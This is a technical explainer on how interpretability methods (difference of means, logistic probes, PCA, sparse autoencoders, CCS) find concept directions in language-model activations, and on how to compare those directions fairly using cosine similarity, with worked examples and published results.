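# Comparing the directions that different methods find for one concept in a language model

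## One concept, several ways to find its direction

A language model is a neural network that continues a text by predicting what comes next. As it processes a text, it produces lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers, who study what such networks compute internally, often treat a concept such as truth or sentiment as a direction in these activations. They have several methods for finding that direction, and the methods sometimes return different ones, even on the same model and texts. Researchers therefore compare the directions, usually by cosine similarity, and draw conclusions from how similar they are.

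### Activations and directions

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most current models. At each layer, the model holds one vector per token, called the activation, which is typically a few thousand numbers long. The activation is the state of the residual stream, the running sum that every layer reads and adds to.

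The choice of token matters as much as the choice of layer. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". These models pass information only forwards through a text, so the activation for "bar" is identical in both sentences and can't be used to tell which meaning is intended. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran an experiment to choose which tokens to use when looking for a truth direction. They asked a model whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is true or false, then replaced its activations, one at a time, with those from a run where the sentence named Toronto instead. Most replacements had little effect. The few that moved the answer towards TRUE were over the city's name, at the end of the sentence (including its full stop), and just before the answer. Marks and Tegmark interpreted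 the activations at the end of the sentence as a summary of the whole statement, so they collected their activations there.

An activation with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space. A direction is a vector in that space for which only the orientation matters, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) are the same direction. When researchers propose a direction for sentiment, they mean that activations lie further along it when the text is more positive. Researchers use directions rather than single neurons because single neurons respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) recount in their review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

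In 2013 researchers noticed that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", which suggests that adding the same gender vector to any male word's vector would give the vector for its female counterpart. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace how this observation grew into the general claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions. They count two new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

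The strong form of the hypothesis, which covers all features, is false because some models place the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak form covers only some features and is almost impossible to refute. Whether a direction exists also depends on how the researcher frames the concept. Lee and colleagues cite a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes on its activations identified stones as white or black with only 62–75% accuracy, but the same kind of probe distinguished "my stone" from "your stone" with 99% accuracy. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a direction makes sense only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the feature and the dataset.

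### Reading a concept and intervening on it

The simpler of a direction's two uses is reading, which means scoring a text for the concept. Researchers scale the direction to length 1, multiply it with an activation number by number, and add up the products to get the score, called an inner product. In a toy model whose activations have only two numbers, the direction (3, 4) has length 5, so it scales to (0.6, 0.8), and the activation (2, 1) gets the score 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. If the direction stands for positive sentiment, a higher score means a more positive text. Each token has its own activation, so researchers also need a way to get one score for the whole text. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests such methods on hundreds of concepts, uses the highest score of any token. Other researchers average the activations across tokens before scoring.

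The other use is intervention, which means changing activations along the direction while the model runs and measuring how its output changes. Adding five times (0.6, 0.8) to the activation (2, 1) gives (5, 5), whose score is 7. Subtracting twice (0.6, 0.8) from (2, 1) gives (0.8, −0.6), whose score is 0, so the activation no longer has any component along the direction. The later layers then compute with the altered activation. In the best-known case, which Lee and colleagues include in their survey, researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's text mentioned the bridge more often when they increased the feature's activation. Marks and Tegmark added their truth direction to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model's answer moved from FALSE to TRUE.

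A direction that can be used to read a concept from a model's activations may not work for intervening on the model. Lee and colleagues separate the claim that a feature can be read from the activations, which a probe can support, from the claim that the model uses the feature to produce its output, which only an intervention can test. Marks and Tegmark found that truth directions from different methods classified the same statements about equally well, but some shifted the model's answers much more than others when used to intervene.

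### Five methods and what they need

The methods differ most obviously in what the researcher has to supply.

| Method | What the researcher supplies | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Texts with and without the concept, labelled | The mean activation of the first group minus the mean of the second |
| Logistic probe | The same labelled texts | The weights of a logistic regression that tells the two groups apart |
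| Principal component | Texts, no labels | The direction along which the activations vary most |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent | A large body of text, no labels | One entry in a learned dictionary of features |
| Contrast-consistent search (CCS) | Contrast pairs, no labels | A probe that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding to one |

A contrast pair is two texts that differ, as far as possible, only in the concept, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is not in France". CCS uses the fact that the two statements have opposite truth values, but doesn't require knowing which is true. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rebuilds the model's activations as a sum of a few vectors from a very large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, or latent, has an encoder vector that detects the feature and a decoder vector that adds it back.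 Jørgensen and Hansen describe a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes without known labels.

Difference of means and the logistic probe both start from a concept the researcher already has in mind, so the directions they find are already labelled. The sparse autoencoder first breaks the activations into parts, and someone must then work out what each part stands for. Sharkey and colleagues treat starting from concepts and starting from a decomposition as the two basic approaches in the field.

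The "no labels" entries in the table need qualifying, though. Wu and colleagues compute their principal component only from texts that contain the concept, and choosing those texts uses labels. Training an SAE takes no labels, but picking the latent for "baseball" out of thousands requires some judgement. This selection step is supervised, and it clearly matters a lot. In AxBench, where the latents came with descriptions written by a language model, SAEs did worse than difference of means both at detecting concepts and at steering the model's text towards them. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched latents to the tags that users had put on their Stack Exchange posts. Steering with these latents came close to AxBench's figure for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, although plain prompting still did better.

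### Cosine similarity and AUROC

Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point the same way. It is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on their directions. It ranges from 1 for vectors with the same direction to −1 for vectors with opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the inner product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), the inner product is zero, so the vectors are perpendicular.

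The cosine compares two directions. To judge how well a single direction separates positive from negative examples of a concept, researchers often use AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher along the direction than a random negative one. Suppose three positive reviews score 5, 3 and 2, and two negative ones score 4 and 1. The positive review scores higher in four of the six positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

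Two directions can have the same high AUROC and still measure different things. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives an example with restaurant reviews. Suppose T is 1 if a review praises the service and 0 if it does not, and N is the same for the food. One score is T, and another is T plus half of N. Under the second score, every review that praises the service gets 1 or 1.5, and every other review gets 0 or 0.5. Both scores therefore separate the reviews perfectly by whether they praise the service, with an AUROC of 1. But changing whether a review praises the food changes only the second score. If an activation consisted of just the two numbers T and N, the two directions would be (1, 0) and (1, 0.5), and their cosine would be 0.89 even though their AUROCs are identical.

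The same thing happens in real models. Klein extracted directions for service sentiment from Qwen2.5-7B, using training reviews in which the opinions of food and service matched 90% of the time. Even for the directions statistically tied for the best AUROC, changing only the opinion of the food moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the distance between the two service classes.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

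The labels needed to compute AUROC exist, but nobody knows the true direction of a concept inside a model. Wu and colleagues raise the same problem for SAEs, which are hard to evaluate because there is no ground-truth set of features to compare them against. The obvious substitute is to compare the methods with one another.

Psychologists have long faced the same problem, since they cannot check a measure of honesty against a person's true honesty. The standard treatment is *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959). Campbell and Fiske call it convergent validity when different measures of one trait agree, and discriminant validity when measures of different traits do not. They consider agreement alone insufficient because each test's score reflects both the trait and the method, so two tests may correlate highly because they share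 either one.

In one study, schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy and honesty, and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. Peer ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with peer ratings of honesty but at only 0.13 with the word-association scores for courtesy, so the ratings mostly reflected the rating method.

Campbell and Fiske also distinguish reliability, which is agreement between very similar ways of measuring a trait, from validity, which is agreement between very different ways. They treat the two as ends of a continuum. Running one method on two separate halves of the data belongs at the reliability end, as *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) does for sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba. Comparing a direction found from labels with one found by an unsupervised search is closer to the validity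 end. Comparing difference of means with a logistic probe falls in between, because the methods differ but use the same activations and labels.

This vocabulary has recently reached AI research. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied it to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They found that benchmarks with a similar design, such as the same scoring format, sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks for the same concept. Klein applies discriminant validity to probes, so a score for service should not change with the food if the service stays the same.

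When several methods find nearly the same direction for a concept, people tend to conclude that the model really has one direction for it, and when the methods find different directions, that at least one is an artefact of its method. Both inferences are reasonable, but they depend on conditions that cosine similarity alone cannot establish.

The main condition for trusting agreement between methods is that they could have disagreed. Two directions found from the same labelled texts share any flaws in those texts. Klein tested this with product reviews, where first-person writing is normally unrelated to sentiment. When Klein selected training reviews so that the two went together 90% of the time, the sentiment directions also picked up first-person writing. Adding or removing a reference to the writer typically moved the score by 12% to 17% of the gap between positive and negative reviews.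 Most of this effect disappeared when the training data no longer linked the two. Directions from difference of means and from a logistic probe could therefore match closely while both partly tracking first-person writing. The cosine between the directions also has to be higher than expected by chance, and higher than the cosine with directions for other concepts.

Disagreement between methods can have less worrying explanations. Each direction may be noisy, so that the same method would give a different vector on a second sample of texts. The methods may also compute different things, since the direction that best separates two groups need not be the one that joins their centres. And the model may not represent the concept as a single direction, as with the days of the week.

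The researchers may also have meant different concepts. Desai and colleagues note that a low correlation between two reasoning benchmarks could mean that one is invalid, or that each captures a legitimate but different idea of reasoning. Lee and colleagues give a similar example for directions. Some researchers study gender through word pairs such as "king" and "queen", and others study gender bias through sentences such as "I asked the nurse a question". Both groups call the feature gender, but a low cosine similarity between their directions would not show that either had made a mistake.

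## Extracting directions that can be compared

Two directions for one concept can also differ because researchers extracted them differently. To rule this out, researchers have to run every method on the same texts and the same activations, taken at a fixed layer and token position. They also have to convert the vectors to common coordinates and settle their signs before scaling them to length 1.

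### Choosing the texts

One set of contrast pairs can provide the data for every method except the SAE, which is already trained on other text. For the SAE, the pairs only help to choose a latent. The pairing matters most for some forms of principal component analysis (PCA), which use the difference between the two members of each pair.

Changing the texts can change the direction even if the method stays the same. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) computed two difference-of-means vectors for the same task at the same layer, one from contrastive examples and one from synthetic ones. The cosine between them was 0.80 in Gemma-3 12B, 0.26 in the smaller Gemma-3 4B, and −0.01 in Qwen-3.5 9B. If one vector had come from PCA, a reader would probably have attributed the difference to the method. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in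 Language Models* (Braun, 2026) compared seven types of training prompt and found that they gave distinct directions for the same behaviour, although the vectors steered the model about equally well.

Pairs should differ only in the concept, but matching them too closely may narrow the concept itself. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, looked for a direction that separates correct programs from incorrect ones. Earlier work had paired a correct program with a model's failed attempt at the same task, and the two often also differed in algorithm, style and variable names. Ribeiro and colleagues instead inserted one small bug into each correct program. On one of their two benchmarks, the direction from these pairs separated correct from buggy versions with high accuracy, but it did not transfer to ranking the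 benchmark's own candidate solutions. The direction may have represented something like "contains this kind of edit" rather than "incorrect".

### Fixing the layer and token position

A cosine between a residual-stream vector from layer 10 and one from layer 20 means little. It can be computed, because the stream has the same number of entries at every layer, but the layers in between add to the stream, and the concept's direction may change.

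It is easy to compare directions from different layers by mistake, since many researchers let validation data pick the best layer for each method. Ribeiro and colleagues did this for each of their configurations. That suits their question of how well each configuration ranks programs, but the resulting vectors wouldn't be suitable for a cosine comparison. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* computed difference of means and logistic probes at one shared layer. That layer was chosen to make differences of means reproducible, and the comparison wasn't repeated at a layer chosen for probes, so the choice may favour difference of means. Computing the cosine at every layer avoids this problem. If the comparison includes an SAE, it has to use the SAE's layer, because an SAE works only on the activations it was trained to reconstruct, while the other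 methods can run at any layer.

Layer numbers can also differ by one between papers. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, count the embedding (a token's vector before any layer has processed it) as layer 1, while Ribeiro and colleagues count it as layer 0. Layer 16 in the first scheme is therefore layer 15 in the second.

Even within one layer, a direction can be extracted from several places. In *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) list the residual stream, the same stream after the model's normalisation step has rescaled it, and the outputs of attention heads, which move information between tokens. They chose the normalised stream because it gave marginally better accuracy in early tests. A direction from the normalised stream is not directly comparable with one from the raw stream.

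Token position also needs care. Activations are commonly taken from the last token, averaged over all tokens, or averaged over the model's response. *Representation Engineering* (2023), an influential early paper on reading and controlling concepts through activations, used a template that ends in a phrase such as "The amount of happiness is", so that the last token comes just before the model's judgement. Reading from the word "happiness" also worked well, but only in the middle layers.

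The best tokens to use depend on the concept. von Rütte and colleagues used the first tokens of the response, each as a separate example, because a model's willingness to comply with a request shows in its first words ("Sorry, I cannot" or "Sure, here is"). Going from 1 token to 16 hardly changed the accuracy of difference of means, but it made PCA, which was already less accurate, noticeably worse. The choice of tokens therefore affects some methods more than others, so comparing methods at different token positions confounds the effect of the method with that of the position.

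Averaging over tokens can also produce a direction that mostly tracks sentence length. In one model tested on Yoruba, *Concept Direction Reliability* found that averaged activations gave a very reproducible sentiment direction at layer 2. Its cosine with a direction for sentence length was 0.997 in absolute value, so the sentiment direction at that layer was almost entirely a length direction. The paper therefore rejected any layer where this absolute cosine reached 0.15.

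Padding is a more mundane source of error. Models usually process several texts at once, and software pads the shorter ones with dummy tokens. If these go on the right, the last position holds a real token only for the longest texts. The code then has to look up the last real token of each text, or the "last-token" direction will partly reflect the dummy tokens.

### Difference of means

Let μ₊ be the mean activation of the texts with the concept and μ₋ the mean of those without it. The difference-of-means direction is

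μ₊ − μ₋

For contrast pairs this equals the average of the differences within pairs, so it doesn't matter which positive text goes with which negative one.

Several published methods are equivalent to this formula. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of steering methods for image models, includes two examples. One subtracts the mean of all activations from the mean of the positive ones, which gives μ₊ − μ₋ times the share of negative examples, and therefore the same direction. The other divides the covariance between activations and a 0/1 label by the variance of the label, which equals μ₊ − μ₋ when there are two classes. A cosine of 1 between any of these directions follows from algebra and is not evidence about the model.

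Von Rütte and colleagues add up the positive activations and subtract the negative ones. With equally many of each, as in their data, this gives the same direction as the difference between the means, μ₊ − μ₋. With three times as many positives, the sum is proportional to 3μ₊ − μ₋, which is μ₊ − μ₋ plus 2μ₊. The extra term points from the origin towards the mean of the positive activations and has little to do with the concept.

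A toy model makes it possible to compare methods by hand. Suppose that each activation has only two numbers, so that every text is a point on a sheet of paper, with the first number as its horizontal position and the second as its vertical position. The covariance of a set of points is a matrix that says how much they vary along each axis and how the variations go together. Here it is the same in every class:

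diag(1, 16)

The points in each class have variance 1 horizontally and 16 vertically, and the two variations are unrelated. The standard deviations are 1 and 4, so each class forms an upright oval cloud four times as tall as it is wide.

The toy model has two concepts, A and B. For each one, half of the texts contain the concept and half do not, and the texts without it centre on (0, 0). Concept A moves the centre of the cloud to (1, 4), and concept B moves it to (4, 1). Neither changes the cloud's shape. The two differences of means are therefore:

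- for A: (1, 4) − (0, 0) = (1, 4)
- for B: (4, 1) − (0, 0) = (4, 1)

The clouds with and without A overlap heavily, because a shift of 1 sideways and 4 upwards is only one standard deviation on each axis. The clouds with and without B barely overlap, because they are four standard deviations apart horizontally, though they are at almost the same height. Yet both differences have the same length, √17, or about 4.1. The formula uses only the centres of the clouds, so the two vectors don't show that B is much easier to detect than A.

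### Logistic probes

A logistic probe turns an activation x into a probability that the text has the concept. It multiplies x by a weight vector w, adds a constant b called the intercept, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

The weight vector w is the probe's direction. Training looks for the w and b that minimise

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

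where n is the number of texts and yᵢ is +1 for a text with the concept and −1 for one without. The first part, the loss, is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The second part, the L2 penalty, grows with the squared length of w.

Activations have thousands of entries, but researchers often have only hundreds of texts. In that case, some weight vector w nearly always separates the classes perfectly. Without a penalty, training would never converge, because lengthening w would always lower the loss. The penalty strength λ matters for comparisons because it can affect the direction of w as well as its length. Many software packages use a parameter C instead, with λ = 1/(Cn), where n is the number of texts, so the penalty weakens as n grows even if C stays the same. *Concept Direction Reliability* uses C = 1 for all its probes.

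The intercept can be dropped after training because it isn't part of the direction. Leaving it out during training can change the direction, because the boundary between the classes then has to pass through the origin. If all the activations lie far from the origin on one side, w must turn to make up for the missing constant, which changes its cosine with other directions. Beaglehole and colleagues train without an intercept because doing so gave them better steering vectors.

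### Principal components

PCA takes a set of vectors zᵢ and finds the direction v of length 1 that maximises

Σ (v·zᵢ)²

When the zᵢ average to zero, this is the direction along which they vary most. "The PCA direction" can refer to quite different things in different papers, because they use different vectors in this formula. In the table, xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻ are the two activations of pair i, and Δᵢ = xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ⁻ is their difference.

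| Variant | Vectors zᵢ |
|---|---|
| Pooled activations | xᵢ − m, where m is the mean of all activations |
| Pair differences with random signs | sᵢΔᵢ, where sᵢ is +1 or −1 at random |
| Pair differences after subtracting their mean | Δᵢ − Δ̄, where Δ̄ is the mean of the differences |

The pooled variant ignores the pairs. Some researchers apply it only to the positive examples. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts from activations, does this and uses PCA to find a set of leading directions for each concept. Von Rütte and colleagues use differences between random pairs of texts. With enough texts, this gives the same direction as the pooled variant, because the difference between two unrelated activations has on average twice the covariance of a single activation, and doubling the covariance doesn't change which direction varies most.

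The random signs in the second variant matter because most PCA software first subtracts the mean of its inputs. With random signs, the differences largely cancel out, so their mean is close to zero and the subtraction removes almost nothing. The signs don't change the sum in the formula, since (−v·Δᵢ)² equals (v·Δᵢ)². Beaglehole and colleagues draw the signs at random, while *Representation Engineering* alternates them from one pair to the next for behaviours such as honesty.

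Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), who built the steering toolkit EasySteer, get the same effect without random numbers. They subtract the midpoint of each pair from both of its activations. This leaves plus and minus half the difference, so the mean is exactly zero.

The third variant, which Ribeiro and colleagues use, subtracts the mean of the differences. For contrast pairs, that mean is μ₊ − μ₋ itself. Researchers can use this variant by accident. EasySteer also offers PCA on the raw pair differences, but if the PCA routine subtracts the mean by default, this is the same as the third variant.

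Zaigrajew and colleagues also scale each pair difference to length 1, so that a few pairs with very large differences cannot dominate the result. Every such choice can change the cosine, so a paper that reports a cosine should describe the inputs as well as the method.

### Sparse autoencoder latents

From an activation x, an SAE computes f, a list of how active each latent is, and then rebuilds the activation as x̂:

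f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder vector of latent k is row k of the weight matrix W_enc, and its decoder vector is column k of W_dec. The two may point in different directions, so researchers have to choose one before they compute a cosine and report which one they used.

The decoder vector is the more common choice, and Xu and colleagues use it in their toolkit after the user selects a latent by searching its description. Like a difference of means, it represents a change in the activations. The encoder vector is closer to the weights of a logistic probe, since both are used in a dot product with an activation. The most natural comparisons are therefore encoder with probe and decoder with difference of means. Reporting all four comparisons takes very little extra work and keeps the result from depending on an unlucky choice of vector.

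Zaigrajew and colleagues also take the difference between the mean SAE latents of positive and negative examples and multiply it by the decoder. Since the decoder is linear, the result is exactly the difference between the mean reconstructions of the two classes. The better the SAE reconstructs the activations, the closer this comes to the ordinary μ₊ − μ₋. A high cosine between the two indicates that the SAE reconstructs well, but doesn't show that any single latent represents the concept.

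### Returning to the same coordinates

Researchers often standardise activations before they train a probe. From each entry xⱼ they subtract its mean mⱼ, and then they divide by its standard deviation sⱼ, which gives zⱼ = (xⱼ − mⱼ)/sⱼ. The trained weights, call them u, apply to z. To get the weights for the original activations, write out one term of the inner product: uⱼzⱼ is (uⱼ/sⱼ)xⱼ plus a constant. So each weight has to be divided by the standard deviation of its entry:

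wⱼ = uⱼ/sⱼ

Forgetting to convert a probe's weights from standardized to original coordinates is a common error in comparing directions. Suppose the standard deviations of two activation entries are 1 and 10 and the trained weights are u = (1, 1). Dividing each weight by its entry's standard deviation gives the weights in the original coordinates, w = (1, 0.1). Both vectors describe the same probe and give the same probability for any text, but the cosine between them is only 0.77.

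The rule is reversed for vectors that describe a change in the activations. A difference of means computed on standardised data has entries (μ₊ⱼ − μ₋ⱼ)/sⱼ, so each entry has to be multiplied by sⱼ to return to the original coordinates. A principal component of standardised data can be converted in the same way, but the result is generally not the principal component of the original data, because standardising changes which direction varies most. For PCA, it is simpler to choose one set of coordinates at the start.

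Converting the weights also doesn't make the probe identical to one trained on the original activations. The L2 penalty on u is Σ sⱼ²wⱼ² in terms of w, so training penalised weight on entries that vary a lot more heavily than it would have without standardising. The conversion in *Concept Direction Reliability* doesn't remove this effect, as the paper acknowledges, so a low cosine between a probe and a difference of means can still be partly due to the penalty.

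With other preprocessing, the weights can't be converted back this way. Von Rütte and colleagues divide each activation by its own length before training their probes, which slightly improved accuracy. Because each text then has its own scaling factor, no single formula can convert the weights back. The practical solution is to apply the same preprocessing before every method or to skip it for all of them.

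### Settling the sign and the length

Flipping a vector turns a cosine of 0.9 into −0.9, so every direction needs to point towards the concept. Difference of means always does, because it runs from the mean of the negative class to the mean of the positive one. For a logistic probe, the sign depends on which class the software treats as positive. The Python library scikit-learn sorts the labels and treats the second as positive, so with the labels "happy" and "sad" the weights point towards sadness. An SAE latent has a fixed sign because its activation is never negative, but it may represent the opposite of the concept. For example, a latent for complaints should have a negative cosine with a direction for positive sentiment.

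PCA doesn't determine the sign of a direction, because v and −v explain the same variance. CCS has the same ambiguity, because nothing in its training identifies which answer is "true". A few labels are enough to choose the sign. Beaglehole and colleagues choose the sign for which scores along the direction correlate positively with the labels. Xu and colleagues flip the vector if the positive class has the lower average score, and Ribeiro and colleagues take a majority vote over labelled examples at each layer.

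A negative cosine is hard to interpret when the sign of either vector is arbitrary. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), cosines between mean-difference and PCA vectors range from −0.54 to 0.32, and the paper describes the pair at −0.54 as pointing in nearly opposite directions. The angle between them is about 123 degrees, whereas opposite vectors are 180 degrees apart. If the sign of the PCA vector was arbitrary, the cosine could equally be 0.54, an angle of 57 degrees, and this pair would show the strongest agreement in the comparison.

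Choosing each vector's sign so that its cosine with the difference of means is positive hides any disagreement in sign between methods, and even unrelated vectors will then show a small positive cosine. If no labels are available, it is better to report the absolute value of the cosine and compare it with the absolute values that unrelated directions give.

The last step is to divide each vector by its length. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, but scores and interventions do, so they can't be compared across directions of different lengths. The original length of a difference of means is worth recording first, because it is the distance between the two class means, which scaling removes.

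## How high the cosines run in published comparisons

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) is one of the earliest comparisons of extraction methods and probably still the most complete. It compares sentiment directions extracted in five ways and reports the cosine for every pair of methods. Most are above 0.8. Later studies on larger models report fewer cosines, and most of those are far lower.

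### Five sentiment directions in GPT-2 small

Tigges and colleagues used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards, and wrote all their prompts from one template: "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and verb were either both positive ("incredible", "enjoyed") or both negative ("horrible", "hated"). They collected first-layer activations over the adjective and kept the verbs for testing. They describe the training set as 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives, but their dataset section mentions a pool of 85 adjectives, with 55 for training.

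Three of the five methods are difference of means, a logistic probe, and PCA on the pooled activations. The fourth, k-means, needs no labels. It clusters the activations into two groups so that each activation lies close to the centre of its group, and its direction runs from one centre to the other.

The fifth is distributed alignment search (DAS). It takes the activation from a positive prompt and replaces its component along a candidate direction with the value from a matching negative prompt. Training adjusts the direction to maximize how much this replacement shifts the model's preference between words such as "great" and "terrible".

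| | Difference of means | Logistic probe | PCA | k-means | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | 0.991 | | | | |
| PCA | 0.946 | 0.902 | | | |
| k-means | 0.831 | 0.794 | 0.880 | | |
| DAS | 0.869 | 0.871 | 0.799 | 0.726 | |
| Random direction | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.024 |

The difference of means and the logistic probe are less than 8 degrees apart. PCA, which does not use the labels, is 19 degrees from the difference of means. The lowest cosine is 0.726, between k-means and DAS, which corresponds to an angle of 43 degrees. That is still about thirty times the highest cosine with the random direction.

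If k-means had split the adjectives exactly by sentiment, its two centres would be the two class means, and the cosine between its direction and the difference of means would be 1. The actual cosine is 0.831, so k-means must have put some adjectives in the wrong group.

Tigges and colleagues concluded that all five vectors are noisy approximations of a single direction. That is plausible for the difference of means, the logistic probe and PCA, but harder to judge for k-means and DAS, because only about half of each vector's squared length (0.726² ≈ 0.53) lies along the other. The rest could be noise or a real difference in what the two methods are designed to find. To tell which, someone would have to repeat each method on other adjectives and see whether the differences persist.

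### Similar directions with different results

Tigges and colleagues also used each direction to score tokens from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, and kept the highest-scoring 0.1% and the lowest-scoring 0.1%. They asked GPT-4 to label each token as positive, neutral or negative in its context, and checked the labels by hand only briefly. The first column of the table below shows how often the labels matched the direction.

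The other two columns show how the directions affect the model's output. For each pair of prompts with opposite sentiment, Tigges and colleagues swapped only the component along the direction, as in DAS training, and counted how often the model's preferred answer flipped. One set of prompts used the template with adjectives not in the training set. The other came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains human-labeled phrases from film reviews. This test used a larger model, Pythia-1.4B, and the figures are each method's best result across layers.

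| Method | Accuracy on web text (GPT-2 small) | Answers flipped, template (Pythia-1.4B) | Answers flipped, real reviews (Pythia-1.4B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | 89% | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| DAS | 86% | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| PCA | 81% | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Difference of means | 80% | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| k-means | 78% | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Random direction | not reported | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The logistic probe's accuracy is 9 points higher than that of the difference of means, although the cosine between them is 0.991. Some of the gap may be sampling error, but a small angle between directions can also change scores a lot. With all directions scaled to length 1, the logistic direction is 0.991 times the difference of means plus 0.134 times a perpendicular direction. If an activation has a component of 1 along the difference of means and 10 along the perpendicular direction, it scores 1 on the difference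 of means and 0.991 + 1.34 = 2.33 on the logistic direction. Tokens with extreme scores are most likely to have large perpendicular components, and Tigges and colleagues chose their tokens by extreme score.

The same two methods also gave different results in a test on negation. In a phrase like "Don't doubt it", "doubt" starts out with a negative score, which should become positive once the model has processed the negation. Tigges and colleagues measured the change in score between the first and tenth layers of GPT-2 small in 27 such phrases. The score changed sign in all of them for the logistic probe and in 89% for the difference of means. The median size of the change was 86% for the probe and 45% for the difference of means.

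In the test on real reviews, DAS flipped the model's answer about three times as often as any other method. Its lead is smaller when measured by how far the model's preference moved, at 47% for DAS, 31% for the logistic probe and 28% for the difference of means. DAS has an advantage because its training uses the same kind of swap as the test. Tigges and colleagues also warned that it may overfit its training data or push activations outside their usual range. But overfitting alone would not explain how a direction trained on a template flipped more than half of the answers on real reviews.

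The cosines come from the first layer of GPT-2 small and the swaps from the best layers of Pythia-1.4B, and Tigges and colleagues did not report cosines for the vectors they used in the swaps. These results therefore don't quite show that directions with a cosine of about 0.87 can differ threefold in their effect on the output.

### Why these cosines are close to a best case

If all positive adjectives had the same activation and all negative adjectives had a different one, difference of means, PCA, k-means and a penalised logistic probe with an intercept would all return the line between those two points, so every cosine would be 1. These methods can disagree only because activations vary within each class. The smaller this variation is relative to the gap between the classes, the closer the cosines come to 1.

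The template allows very little other variation. The words before the adjective are the same in every prompt, and the activation over the adjective cannot depend on anything after it, so the dataset amounts to one activation per adjective. Tigges and colleagues chose adjectives with strong sentiment and split them evenly between the classes.

The cosines also depend on the layer. In the first layer, the model has done little more than look up each word's embedding. Tigges and colleagues plotted their adjectives' embeddings along the top two principal components and found that the positive and negative words formed separate clusters. Adjectives and verbs left out of the PCA also fell into the right clusters. Sentiment is thus one of the main ways these particular words differ before the model has processed any context.

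Directions trained on the template and tested on real reviews worked best in layers near the middle of the model, but the cosines were measured in the first layer. The sentiment direction also gave sensible scores on web text, which suggests it isn't just an artefact of the template. Still, the high cosines are a poor guide to the cosines a researcher will find in a middle layer with varied sentences.

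Results for truth are similar when the data are equally controlled. Marks and Tegmark built sets of true and false statements that varied little in structure or subject. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, the true and false statements separated clearly in the top two principal components. The plots show that PCA can recover truth from such data, but not how close the first component is to a difference of means.

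### Difference of means and PCA on larger models

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* gives the most useful published cosines for newer models. For each of five traits, the paper uses 50 contrast pairs to compute a difference of means and the first principal component of the activations, at the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The table lists three cosines from Tigges and colleagues for GPT-2 small, followed by all ten from this paper.

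| Concept | Model | Layer | Pair of methods | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-2 small | first | Difference of means, logistic probe | 0.991 |
| Sentiment | GPT-2 small | first | Difference of means, PCA | 0.946 |
| Sentiment | GPT-2 small | first | Difference of means, k-means | 0.831 |
| Sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16 of 32 | Difference of means, PCA | −0.539 |
| Sentiment | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 18 of 36 | Difference of means, PCA | 0.205 |
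| Truthfulness | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16 of 32 | Difference of means, PCA | 0.084 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 18 of 36 | Difference of means, PCA | −0.321 |
| Formality | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16 of 32 | Difference of means, PCA | 0.198 |
| Formality | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 18 of 36 | Difference of means, PCA | 0.144 |
| Politeness | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16 of 32 | Difference of means, PCA | 0.317 |
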